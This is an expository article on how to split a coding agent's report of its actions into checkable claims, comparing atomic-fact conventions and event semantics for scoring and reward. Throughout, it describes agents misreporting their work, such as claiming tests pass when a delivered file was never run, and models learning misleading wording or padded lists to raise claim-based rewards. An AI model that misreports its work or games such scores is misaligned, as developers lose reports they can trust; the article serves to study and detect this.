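# How finely to split an AI agent's report of its actions into claims for checking

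## Why an agent's report has to be split, and what the size of the pieces changes

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands and looks at the output. When it stops, it writes a short report of what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, treat a report as the agent's full account of its work at one point in a conversation, and a claim as a checkable statement inside it. Developers who delegate a task and come back later often read only the report before accepting the work, and an agent that resumes the job in a new session has to rely on what was written down in the earlier one.

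Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they annotated, which is good reason to check reports before relying on them and to train models to write accurate ones. Both require first deciding what counts as one claim. "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs" could be counted as one claim, two, or eight. In the example worked through below, this choice moves the same report's score from 0 to 0.875.

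### The report and the records behind it

A checker, meaning the model or program that judges a claim, can draw on two kinds of record. The first is the trace, also called a "transcript" or "trajectory", which Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines as the complete record of one attempt, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and the intermediate results. The second is the environment state, meaning the files, test results and running services at the time of the check. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that the flight is booked, but the booking happened only if the database holds a reservation.

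A trace can be long, and most of it has no bearing on any given claim. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) present a tool that records sessions of the coding agent Codex. It keeps the messages, tool calls and tool results, ties each command to its output, and links a final claim back to the edits, files and checks that support it. They point out that a flat log records what happened but doesn't identify which events matter for a particular conclusion. A reviewer therefore starts from the claim and works backwards. If the claim joins two unrelated assertions, the reviewer has to run two searches but can give only one verdict.

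Checking a claim about the past ("I ran the tests") requires the trace, while checking one about the present ("the tests pass") requires the current state, or a trace recent enough to stand in for it. The trace may not match the current state. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

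An agent can report an unfinished task accurately or describe a successful one wrongly, so Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the task. Many training set-ups check only the work and ignore the report, which is a sound precaution for scoring the work but does not penalize false reports. For example, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an environment that computes the score from its own record of what a verification program returned, so a model's false claim that its code verifies neither raises nor lowers its score. Evaluators that do read the report can be misled by its tone. Advani (2026) found, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, that model judges take confident closing language as evidence that the task is complete.

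### From report to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, one attempt, or episode, lasts up to 20 turns. In each turn the model issues one action, and the environment executes it and returns an observation. In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe each training instance as an environment, a task and a verifier that judges completion, and they list verifiers whose rewards do not accurately reflect the model's progress among the recurring failures. A reward for reporting can fail in the same way, for example because of how it divides the report into claims.

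Turning a report into a reward takes three steps. The first is decomposition, or splitting, in which a prompted language model called the extractor reads the report and returns a list of claims.

In the second step, the checker compares each claim with the evidence. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built, performs both steps. It receives the complete report and the record of work up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and labels each one Faithful or Unfaithful, giving its evidence and reasons. The human annotators who produced the reference labels followed a stricter rule than "true or false". They labeled a claim Faithful only if the evidence supported its scope, its conditions and the state it refers to. They labeled a claim Unfaithful only if they had counterevidence or the claim went beyond the records, and the lack of a test was not enough by itself. They left claims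 unresolved when the records could not settle them. The evaluation covered 2,356 settled claims from 409 reports, or nearly six per report, which gives some idea of the size of claim people find natural when annotating real work.

The third step combines the verdicts. The simplest rule is factual precision, the share of extracted claims that the checker supports:

R = S / T

where S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) writes out this share as the factuality part of a reinforcement learning reward for long prose answers.

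Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, give a fuller account of such a reward in use. They trained a model on fact-seeking questions and found that precision alone taught it to write short answers, because one correct fact earns the same perfect score as fifty. Their reward therefore has three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

Here F is the number of supported claims, T is the total, and B is 1 if a model judges the answer better than a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. The second term rewards detail by counting claims, so the way the extractor splits an answer affects the reward twice. The size of the claims also affects how much work checking takes, since each claim needs its own check. Chen and colleagues had to cut the time to verify one answer from about two minutes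 to under five seconds before they could run the check during training.

The training algorithm they used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then shifts the model towards the above-average answers. The difference between the scores of two reports on similar work therefore matters more than how high either score is.

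Both reward formulas come from work on long prose answers. For agent reports, Yang and colleagues built and tested the first two steps, extraction and checking. They propose using the resulting claim-level feedback to train agents, but say its effect remains to be tested.

### One report at four sizes

Suppose a project has four failing tests. An agent edits the code under test, and three of the tests then pass while one still fails. It also correctly updates the README, the file that documents the project. Its report reads, "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs."

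In the table, this report's score is the plain share of its claims that are true. The last column shows the score if the agent's edits had fixed none of the four tests and everything else were the same.

| Split | True claims | Score | Score if all four tests still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole report as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One claim per action | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One claim per test, plus the docs | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
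| Eight very small facts | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The eight small facts are that (1) there were tests, (2) they were failing, (3) the agent changed something, (4) the change was to the code under test, (5) the tests now pass, (6) there are docs, (7) the agent changed them, and (8) the change brought them up to date. Only the fifth, that the tests now pass, is false.

In the original situation, each of the four splits contains exactly one false claim. The score is therefore 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of claims, and the agent's conduct has no effect on the differences between rows. The last column also shows that more claims do not always give more information. The eight-fact split has the most claims, but its score is the same whether one test fails or four, because it combines all four tests in "the tests now pass" and uses its extra claims for other facts. Only the split with one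 claim per test gives a score that reflects how much of the repair failed.

The consequences for training follow from the comparison that GRPO makes. Imagine that the model, having done the same work, also produces an honest report: three of the four tests now pass, one still fails, and the docs are up to date. Every claim in it is true, so it scores 1 however finely the extractor splits it. Its lead over the false report is 1 when the whole report is one claim, 0.5 with two claims, 0.2 with five and 0.125 with eight. In a group made up of these two reports, the honest one would stand above the average by half of that lead, so by 0.5 at the coarsest size and about 0.06 at the finest. (Versions of GRPO that also divide by the spread of the group's rewards would restore the gap in so simple a group. They would not reliably do so where the reward has other terms that vary more.)

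When the claims are too coarse, one verdict has to cover both true and false parts. A strict checker gives this report 0, the same score it would give an agent that had fixed nothing and never opened the README. A lenient checker may pass the whole sentence because most of it is true. When the claims are too fine, statements that nobody doubted, such as "there were tests", together count for more than the one the user's next decision depends on. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a related effect in prose, where a reward based on claim counts rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

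Current work on agents often gives one verdict on a whole report. *AgentSWE* judges the final report as a whole and counts it as unsupported if the records contradict it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, give each run of a file-review task one of four labels, according to whether the agent read every file and, if it did not, what it told the user. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions, the instructions tell the judge to look for evidence on each of the agent's claims but then return a single flag, which is positive if even one claim oversold the work. One label apiece is reasonable for counting how many reports or sessions mislead, which is the purpose of these designs. Used as a reward, though, a single flag would give a model no credit for correcting two false claims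 out of three. Smyth and colleagues distinguish the evidence a grader can inspect from the granularity of its feedback, since a grader can read an entire trace and still return one number.

The method of splitting affects scores for real text as well as for invented examples. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) took existing biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and varied only how the text was split. The share of supported claims changed with the method. The average number of claims per biography that the original sentences supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, depending on the method. These were English biographies, and the size of the effect may well differ for agent reports, which are shorter and concern events, but the same arithmetic applies to any score that divides by a number of claims.

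### What a good split has to do

Wanner and colleagues use a deliberately false sentence, "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic," to show what a split must do. A split that keeps only "mathematician" misses most of the content. One that produces "Babbage was a dancer" adds content that isn't in the sentence. If "philosopher and food critic" stays joined, a checker can't tell which half is wrong. The first three requirements below correspond to these failures. The fourth matters most when the score is used to compute a reward.

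- **Cover everything the report asserts.** If the extractor drops the half about the tests, the example report scores 1 of 1, and the false part goes unexamined.
- **Add nothing.** An extractor might write "the agent ran the full test suite after its last edit". The agent never wrote that, and if it is untrue the agent takes the blame for the extractor's invention. Wanner and colleagues recommend testing each claim against the original sentence and discarding those it does not support. With their own method this removed 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography on average, and with a method based on grammatical parsing it removed about 4.
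- **Locate the false part.** The verdicts should let a reader see which test still fails, and that the docs are fine.
- **Keep the score from depending on wording.** Suppose the agent lists the four tests by name in place of "the failing tests". An extractor that makes one claim per named item now finds five claims where it found two, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 although the agent has asserted the same thing. A model in training could learn to write lists for that reason alone.

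The third and fourth requirements can conflict. Wanner and colleagues rank splitting methods by how many claims they produce that the original text supports, which makes sense when the aim is to find every error in a biography. Applied to the example, this ranking would put the split into eight facts, where the false claim counts least, above the split into two actions.

The split that did best in the table also requires information that is not in the report. The report mentions "the failing tests", but only the trace shows that there were four and which ones they were. To write one claim per test, an extractor therefore has to read the trace, which gives it more material from which to add things the agent never asserted.

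## The atomic-fact conventions developed for encyclopedic text

Most methods for splitting text into claims come from research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. Most current definitions of a claim date from 2023 and 2024, when several research groups wanted to measure how much of a chatbot's long answer was true. They usually tested on short biographies, checked against Wikipedia, and extracted the claims with models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Evaluators still use these definitions with newer models. *OpenFActScore* (2025) reimplements the earliest one with open models, and *Only Say What You Know* uses another, VeriScore, with GPT-5 splitting the text and checking the claims. None of the studies in this section tested agent reports, so how far their findings apply to them is debatable.

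### FActScore: one piece of information per claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argue in *FActScore* that a sentence is too large a unit to check. In biographies written by ChatGPT, sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. If an annotator must give such a sentence a single verdict, "false" hides the true parts, and annotators apply "partly supported" inconsistently. *FActScore* instead uses the atomic fact, defined as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". A text's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that the reference supports, the same S / T as in the previous section.

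The definition doesn't specify what counts as one piece, so in practice that depends on the prompt. Min and colleagues instructed a language model to break each sentence into "independent facts", showed it worked examples, and had people correct the output. The correctors merged the model's facts in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so they found the facts too small about twice as often as too large.

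One of the worked examples splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, whom NASA selected in 1963 and who was the back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission. It turns his selection into five facts, each repeating the one before and adding a detail: he became an astronaut, one of the third group, one of the third group selected, and so on. It also lists "He served as the Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission", which is false because he was only the back-up. Dropping a qualifier can also make an agent's report false, as when "I ran the migration as a dry run" becomes "I ran the migration", since a dry run is a rehearsal that changes nothing.

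The score rests on three assumptions, which Min and colleagues state openly:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the reference supports a given fact.
- Every fact matters equally.
- The pieces of information in the reference do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the two together come reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

Some facts depend on others. One biography said a performer appeared in a television show, but Wikipedia did not support this. Annotators therefore labeled the accompanying fact, that the title is a television show, "Irrelevant", and it counted in the total but not among the supported facts. This rule is worth keeping because it gives a false statement no credit for the background attached to it. The automated version of FActScore has no such label because it asks a model only whether each fact is true or false.

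### WiCE, SAFE and VeriScore: larger or more selective units

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses human-written Wikipedia sentences and the web pages they cite. Its instruction, "Segment the following sentence into individual facts", is close to FActScore's, but its method produces larger pieces. Sentences yielded 3.0 subclaims on average, excluding sentences with only one subclaim or more than six. Neither of the method's two requirements favors small pieces. The subclaims had to cover the whole sentence, which held for 92.3% of sentences, and each subclaim had to represent the sentence faithfully, which held for 97.7% of subclaims.

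Larger claims are more likely to be only partly true. Kamoi and colleagues labeled such claims "partially supported" and had annotators mark the unsupported words. The label applied to 18.2% of subclaims in their development set, and about a quarter of the words in those subclaims lacked support. Marking the unsupported words is thus an alternative to splitting the claim again.

Wei and colleagues designed SAFE (2024) to extend FActScore's small unit to other subjects. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes its three steps. A model extracts facts with FActScore's prompt, rewrites vague references such as pronouns, and drops facts that are not relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so their criticism needs some caution, but the SAFE output they reproduce supports it. From text about a museum, SAFE produced four overlapping claims: Longwood House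 is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. Elsewhere it extracted the claim "3.2 is a number".

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' method, extracts "verifiable claims" rather than the smallest possible units. Each claim describes a single event or state, together with the modifiers needed to identify it, such as time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." therefore remains one claim with three parts. The extractor also receives neighboring sentences, so it can replace pronouns while splitting, and it skips advice, opinion and fiction. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, keeps the same definition of a claim.

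Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. This is weak evidence about how large claims should be, because the raters were choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. Larger claims are also harder to confirm, since VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. In a second test, annotators compared 320 claims with search results and could confirm only 55%. They found 2.8% contradicted, and for another 40%, the results neither supported nor contradicted at least one part of the claim.

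VeriScore also penalizes answers that contain too few supported claims. It combines precision with a recall term, min(S / K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims across the models' answers on that kind of question. Because K is a count of claims, a value measured with one splitting rule can't be used with another.

### Splitting down to single properties and relations

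Wanner and colleagues took the opposite approach. They started from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact as a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. They combined this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, which treats an event as a thing that can have its own properties. Each of their subclaims gives one property of one thing or one relation between two things.

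Wanner and colleagues applied the scheme by rewriting FActScore's 21 worked examples by hand. One sentence describes an actor's debut in the film *The Moon is the Sun's Dream* and the smaller roles that followed. FActScore splits it into 6 facts, while Wanner and colleagues split it into 14, including that the actor had a debut, that it occurred in 1992, and that the smaller roles came after it. Making the order of events a separate claim would be useful for agent reports, where it often matters whether the agent ran the tests before or after its last edit.

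Russell's theory does not settle the size of a claim by itself. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, also build on it. They define an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about a property or a relation, and require four things of it:

- It can't be divided further without losing meaning.
- It carries enough information to avoid ambiguity or conflict with the original.
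- It is worth checking, which excludes opinion and common knowledge.
- A reader can judge it without the surrounding text.

Their annotators drew 4,956 claims from 500 Chinese answers, or about two per factual sentence. That is less than half of what Min and colleagues counted in ChatGPT's English biographies. The texts differ too much for an exact comparison, but these annotators clearly did not take "indivisible" to mean very small. Models had trouble reproducing their choices. Given three worked examples, the best model not trained on the task scored 20.6% on a measure that counts only exact matches, and a model trained on 350 of the annotated answers reached 41.1%. The models tested were GPT-3.5 and open models of up to about 11 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

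### Seven ways to split the same biographies

Wanner and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how splitting affects scores. They ran seven splitting set-ups on the same biographies. Five rely only on prompting a language model. A sixth also gives the model a grammatical parse of the sentence. The seventh, PredPatt, extracts claims from a parse by rule and uses the model only to make them readable. The table shows averages over the 12 models that wrote the biographies.

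| Set-up | Claims per biography | Claims the source sentence supports | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single properties and relations | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| FActScore prompt with fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| FActScore examples, instruction to split "as much as possible" | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
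| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

Precision ranges from 24.1% to 35.3%, but claim size explains little of that spread. PredPatt scored lowest, and it often produced claims the text did not make. From a mention of "civil rights" it derived "Rights are civil", and from a sentence about John Nash's degrees it derived "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without PredPatt, the range shrinks to 2.3 percentage points. The finest and coarsest splits both score 33.0%, although the finest produces more than twice as many claims.

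The overall scores tie, but the gaps between models change with the size of the claims. ChatGPT leads Alpaca 65B, an early open model, by 8.6 points under the WiCE prompt and by 4.2 points under the finest split. InstructGPT scores slightly above Alpaca 65B under the WiCE prompt and almost four points below it under the finest split. Some of this is noise from the splitting. When Wanner and colleagues discarded claims that the source sentence did not support, the reversal disappeared and so did the overall tie, with 35.6% for the finest split and 37.2% for WiCE. The gap between two texts' scores can still change with the splitting rule, and in reinforcement learning that gap determines what a model learns.

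There is another reason not to apply the tie to agent reports. About two thirds of the claims in these biographies lacked support, so finer splitting multiplied false details along with true ones. Agent reports are probably more like the example of the failing tests, where finer splitting added only true claims. Yang and colleagues found no false or unsupported claim in most of the reports they annotated.

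Wanner and colleagues had no reference splits to compare with, so they ranked the methods by DecompScore, the figure in the third column of the table. DecompScore penalizes omissions and gives no credit for invented facts. But it favors whichever faithful method splits most, as the split into eight small facts showed. The five overlapping facts about Collins's selection would earn five points, while a single full statement would earn one. Wanner and colleagues therefore also judge the splits by reading them. Later evaluation schemes such as Claimify measure several qualities separately.

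Another problem with checking an agent report's claims against the source sentence alone is that it would reject the split with one claim per test, because the test names come from the trace. The check would have to let the extractor use the trace to identify what the report refers to, but still reject assertions the report never made.

The experiment also suggests that a prompt's worked examples affect splitting more than its written instructions do. Two set-ups used FActScore's worked examples with different instructions, one of which told the model to split as much as possible. They produced 32.6 and 32.9 claims per biography, and identical claims for the sentence about Nash. When Wanner and colleagues kept the example sentences but changed how they were split, the count rose to 43.5. Cutting the number of fixed examples from seven to one added only 1.3 claims per biography. The extractor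 in all these runs was a GPT-3.5 model, and newer models may follow written instructions more closely. Even so, anyone who writes a splitting rule for agent reports should expect the worked examples to define the unit in practice, and should write them from agent reports, because FActScore's examples split sentences about people such as actors and astronauts.

### The pull back towards self-contained claims

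Small claims can lose the context that makes them checkable. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which states that she was a medallist at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Outside the biography, the claim identifies her only by name, so a checker may confirm it with a document about a different Ann Jansson. Replacing the pronoun with a name doesn't solve this, because the claim needs enough detail to identify which Ann Jansson is meant.

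Gunjal and Durrett define a molecular fact by two conditions. It must have the same meaning on its own as it had in the text, and it must add as little as possible to achieve this. Of the rewordings that identify the right person, they count as minimal the one that the most documents would fully support. "The Swedish footballer" meets this condition, but a version that adds her birth date and club does not, because few documents mention those details and a checker would have to confirm them too. Their method uses one prompt to ask a model whether the name is ambiguous and what kind of detail would settle it, and a second prompt to add that detail.

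Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often adding too much context changes the verdict on a claim. They had a model rewrite 812 claims to stand alone, then generated evidence that supported each original claim but omitted some other fact added in the rewrite. With a loosely worded rewriting prompt, 13.4% of claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% for SAFE's stricter prompt. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and judged that the rewrite had added too much in 72.5% of them for the loose prompt and 43.8% for SAFE's. On average, about 6% of claims were affected, or about one claim in a text with fifteen.

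Ambiguity in agent reports is usually about which tests, which version of a file or which moment the agent means, and rarely about names. A self-contained form of "the tests pass" might be "the four tests that failed at the start pass after the last edit". The rule of choosing the wording with the most supporting documents does not transfer, because there is usually only one trace and one environment. Its purpose still applies, so the extractor should add only what identifies the tests and the moment.

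A more recent proposal tries to keep context and small units together. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, write each fact as a base triple of subject, relation and object, to which they attach qualifiers for time, place, cause, condition and the like. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. The checker sees the whole fact and marks which part is wrong. The score then counts the triple as one unit and each qualifier as one more:

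TriQuaScore = supported units / all units

Repeated units count once. If the year were the only error, the French example would score 2 of 3, but 0 of 1 under VeriScore.

Liu and colleagues tested the score on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already annotated for FActScore. Across five models, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by 8.7 to 9.0. When they kept TriQua's facts but gave each a single verdict, the difference grew to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. Counting the qualifiers separately therefore brought the scores closer to the human ones. However, the human score was also a share of atomic facts, so a method that counts small units has a built-in advantage. The test shows that TriQua approximates FActScore well, but not whether FActScore's unit is the right one.

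On a set of short claims that came with their evidence, splitting did not improve F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Method | F1, larger Qwen3.5 model | F1, smaller Qwen3.5 model |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker (plain triples) | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Liu and colleagues attribute most of TriQua's deficit to its rejecting a whole claim whenever one part was rejected. Many statements in agent reports are equally short, and the relevant part of the trace is often available, so it may be better not to split some of them.

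TriQua's qualifiers suit agent reports because they can hold details such as "on the staging server" or "with caching disabled", but its scoring rule suits them less well. A unit loses credit only if it contains the words the checker marked as wrong. Suppose an agent reports that it fixed the login bug in the session module without changing the public interface, but the bug is still there. The triple fails, but both qualifiers may keep their credit, giving a score of 2 out of 3. FActScore's rule for dependent facts would give 0 out of 3.

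### The conventions applied to an agent's report

The table shows "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs" split by hand under three conventions, following the worked examples or definition of each. As before, the agent repaired three of the four failing tests, and the docs are correct. Another person might split the sentence slightly differently.

| Convention | Claims | True if one test still fails | True if all four still fail |
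|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | The tests had been failing. The agent fixed tests. The agent fixed the failing tests. The agent updated the docs. | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Single properties and relations | The tests had been failing. The agent made a fix. The fix covered the failing tests. The agent made an update. The update was to the docs. | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| VeriScore | The agent fixed the failing tests. The agent updated the docs. | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

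VeriScore's split is the easiest to read, but its score doesn't distinguish a repair that mostly worked from one that failed completely. The two finer splits do, more or less by accident, because each includes a weaker claim ("The agent fixed tests", "The agent made a fix") that is true once one test passes. But they would give the same score for one repaired test as for three, and they give an agent that repaired nothing at least half of the full score.

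Atomic-fact conventions developed for biographies work less well for agent reports because an agent changes things as it works. A person's birthplace does not change, and Min and colleagues could check every biography against a single copy of Wikipedia from April 2023. An agent's trace may contain a test run with four failures, then one with two, then one with one. Each output was correct at the time, but together they violate the assumption that the reference contains no conflicts. "The tests pass" has no definite truth value until the claim specifies a moment, and a checker that searches the trace for any supporting passage can find one that a later edit has made obsolete.

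Missing evidence also means something different in an agent's trace than in Wikipedia. Min and colleagues' annotators marked a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia did not contain it. This was a tolerable simplification, because 3 of 30 such facts about little-known people had support elsewhere on the web. A complete trace includes every command the agent ran, so the absence of a test run is strong evidence against "I ran the tests". It is much weaker evidence against "the function handles empty input", which may be true even though nobody tried it. A single "not found" label would treat the two claims alike.

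The claims in a report also depend on one another. In "I found the cause, fixed it and confirmed the fix with the test suite", each step relies on the one before. If the agent misidentified the cause, the statement that the tests passed is still true, but the passing tests don't confirm the fix. Biographies contain some chains like this, which is why Min and colleagues needed the "Irrelevant" label, but in reports of work they are normal.

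Whether the evidence supports a claim is also more open to dispute in agents' reports than in biographies. Even for biographies, Min and colleagues traced about 70% of the annotator disagreements they examined to facts that were inherently debatable, such as whether someone who produced one music video "was a producer". Agents' reports often use words like "fixed", "cleaned up" and "improved", which have no agreed threshold. Min and colleagues also say that their score may not suit human-written text that is nuanced and contains intentional or implicit deception. The same problem could arise with agents, because a model that earns reward for its reports has a reason to choose wording that is defensible but misleading.

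The word "fixed" raises another difficulty that none of the three splits in the table resolves, because it means both that the agent changed something and that the tests now pass. In the example, the agent made the change but only partly achieved the result. The encyclopedic conventions divide sentences at conjunctions, modifiers and names but leave the verb whole, so they don't separate the true claim in "fixed" from the false one. This does little harm in biographies, where a sentence like "She directed two films" reports a finished act with no separate result to check.

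## Units built around an action and its result

"I fixed the failing tests" is true only if the agent did something and the tests now pass. Philosophers and linguists have studied sentences of this kind since the 1950s, and their work helps in deciding which parts belong in one claim. But researchers have drawn on the same analysis for both very small claims and fairly large ones, so it doesn't settle the question by itself.

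### The event behind an action sentence

The usual starting point is "The Logical Form of Action Sentences", a 1967 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson that appears in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). One of its examples is "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight", which implies that Jones buttered the toast. But treating the long sentence as a relation among five things (Jones, the toast, the bathroom, the knife and midnight) and "Jones buttered the toast" as a relation between two doesn't show why the second sentence follows from the first.

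Breaking the long sentence into several short ones creates a different problem. As Davidson points out, the short sentences don't imply that any one action had all the features. Jones might have buttered toast in the bathroom on one occasion and with a knife on another.

Davidson's solution was to give the verb an extra place for an event. Treated this way, "I fixed the failing tests" becomes

∃e Fixed(I, the failing tests, e)

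where ∃e means "there is an event e such that". Time, place and instrument then become further statements about e. Davidson compares this to describing a house. A buyer can keep adding that it is downtown, or that it has four bedrooms, and each addition concerns the same house.

The linguist and philosopher Terence Parsons extended the analysis in 1990. Itegulov and Lebedeva (2018), in *Handling Verb Phrase Anaphora with Dependent Types and Events*, set the two versions side by side. In Parsons's version, the doer and the thing acted on (the "patient") also become separate statements about the event:

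∃e [Fixing(e) ∧ Agent(e, I) ∧ Patient(e, the failing tests)]

The sign ∧ means "and", and each statement it joins is a conjunct. This is the neo-Davidsonian form that Wanner and colleagues combined with Russell's atomic facts.

Qian and Amblard (2011), in *Event in Compositional Dynamic Semantics*, describe two properties of modifiers that this form explains. Reordering them doesn't change whether the sentence is true, and dropping one leaves a sentence that still follows from the original. Both properties hold for "on the staging server", but some details in an agent's report can't be dropped. "I fixed most of the failing tests" does not imply "I fixed the failing tests", so "most of" has to stay in the claim, as does "as a dry run".

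Davidson found a related difficulty with "slowly". Someone who swims the English Channel in fifteen hours makes a slow crossing but a fast swim, so whether "it was slow" is true depends on what the event is being compared with. Words like "thorough" and "minimal" in agents' reports also depend on a comparison. A thorough review of one file may be a superficial review of the whole change. An extractor that makes "the review was thorough" a separate claim removes the information needed to judge it.

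### Where to cut the logical form

Parsons's formula is a list joined by "and", which suggests making one claim per conjunct. *NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) does this for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Each conjunct of the second text becomes a short English statement called an atom. For "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee", a language model following the paper's examples produced eight atoms, including "There are people climbing", "There is a purpose for people climbing a tree" and "The thing people are trying to get is down", the last of which Srikanth and Rudinger mark as invalid.

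Another of their examples shows how such a split would affect a score. The premise describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, and the sentence to judge is "two men cut grass by hand". The premise supports four of the sentence's six atoms (there are two people, people are cutting, they are cutting grass, and there is a method of cutting it) and contradicts the other two. The false sentence would therefore get a factual precision score of 4 out of 6.

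Srikanth and Rudinger use a stricter rule, counting the sentence as contradicted if any atom is and as entailed only if every atom is. Even under this rule, all six models they tested were less accurate when they judged the atoms than when they judged the whole sentence, by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points. The test used 1,000 short examples derived from image captions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models. The rule also explains part of the drop, since one wrong verdict on an atom can change the result for the sentence.

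*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) cites Davidson's paper for the idea that a sentence is equivalent to a set of smaller facts, but splits sentences much less finely. It divides its main example into two claims: that charity can be wrong when done with the wrong intentions, and that it can be wrong when it perpetuates dependency. CLATTER instructs a model to split a text, look for evidence for each part and combine the verdicts. Across four reasoning models and three datasets, accuracy was on average 3.76 points higher with these instructions than with no instructions on how to decide. Four models without reasoning training also improved on two of the datasets but did worse on the third, which consisted of summaries. These results are compatible with using clause-sized claims but provide little evidence about the best size, because the instructions changed the search for evidence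 as well as the splitting.

Event semantics therefore permits both sizes. There is still a good logical reason to keep an event together with its participants. In Parsons's formula, a single ∃e covers all three conjuncts, so one event has to satisfy them all. If each conjunct becomes a claim of its own, each needs its own "there is an event":

∃e Fixing(e)
∃e Agent(e, I)
∃e Patient(e, the failing tests)

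"The agent fixed the failing tests" implies that there was a fixing, that the agent did something, and that something happened to the failing tests. But these three claims together don't imply the original sentence. Suppose the agent fixed a typo in the README and moved the failing tests to another folder. All three claims are true, although the agent never fixed the tests. Errors of this kind always make the report look more accurate than it is, because the separate claims together assert less than the sentence they came from.

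An extractor can split "the agent fixed the failing tests" into "there was a fixing", "the agent did it" and "the fix covered the failing tests", which keeps the parts connected. But the checker has to find the fix before it can judge the last two claims, so they aren't separate from the first. If there was no fix, all three fail, and one false statement counts as three errors. The first two claims are also useless on their own, because a user gains nothing from learning that some fixing took place somewhere in the session and usually knows already that the agent was the one working. The user needs to know whether the agent fixed these tests, which takes one claim.

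Davidson had a different doubt about separating the doer from the thing acted on. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda had proposed dividing "The King insulted the Queen" into one part about each. Davidson objected that "My spaceship was flown" would then no longer imply that someone flew it. This objection matters less than the argument above, since it concerns logical notation and Davidson later agreed with Castañeda on the general point.

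### What "fixed" conveys

Neither formula shows that the tests should now pass. Davidson was aware of this limit. "I flew my spaceship" and "I sank the Bismarck" have the same logical form, but a person who flies a ship also flies, while a person who sinks one need not sink. Such implications come from the meaning of the verb.

In the 1957 paper "Verbs and Times", the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted verbs by how they relate to time. Some describe activities that can stop at any point, such as running or pushing a cart. Others describe actions that must reach an end point to count as done, such as running a mile. A simple test is whether "for" or "in" fits the time phrase, since an agent edits code *for* an hour but fixes a bug *in* an hour.

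Moens and Steedman (1988), in *Temporal Ontology and Temporal Reference*, divide an event with an end point into three parts: a preparatory process, a culmination and a consequent state. In a climb, these are the climbing, reaching the summit and being at the top. In a code fix, they are the diagnosis and editing, the change that makes the tests pass, and the state in which the tests pass.

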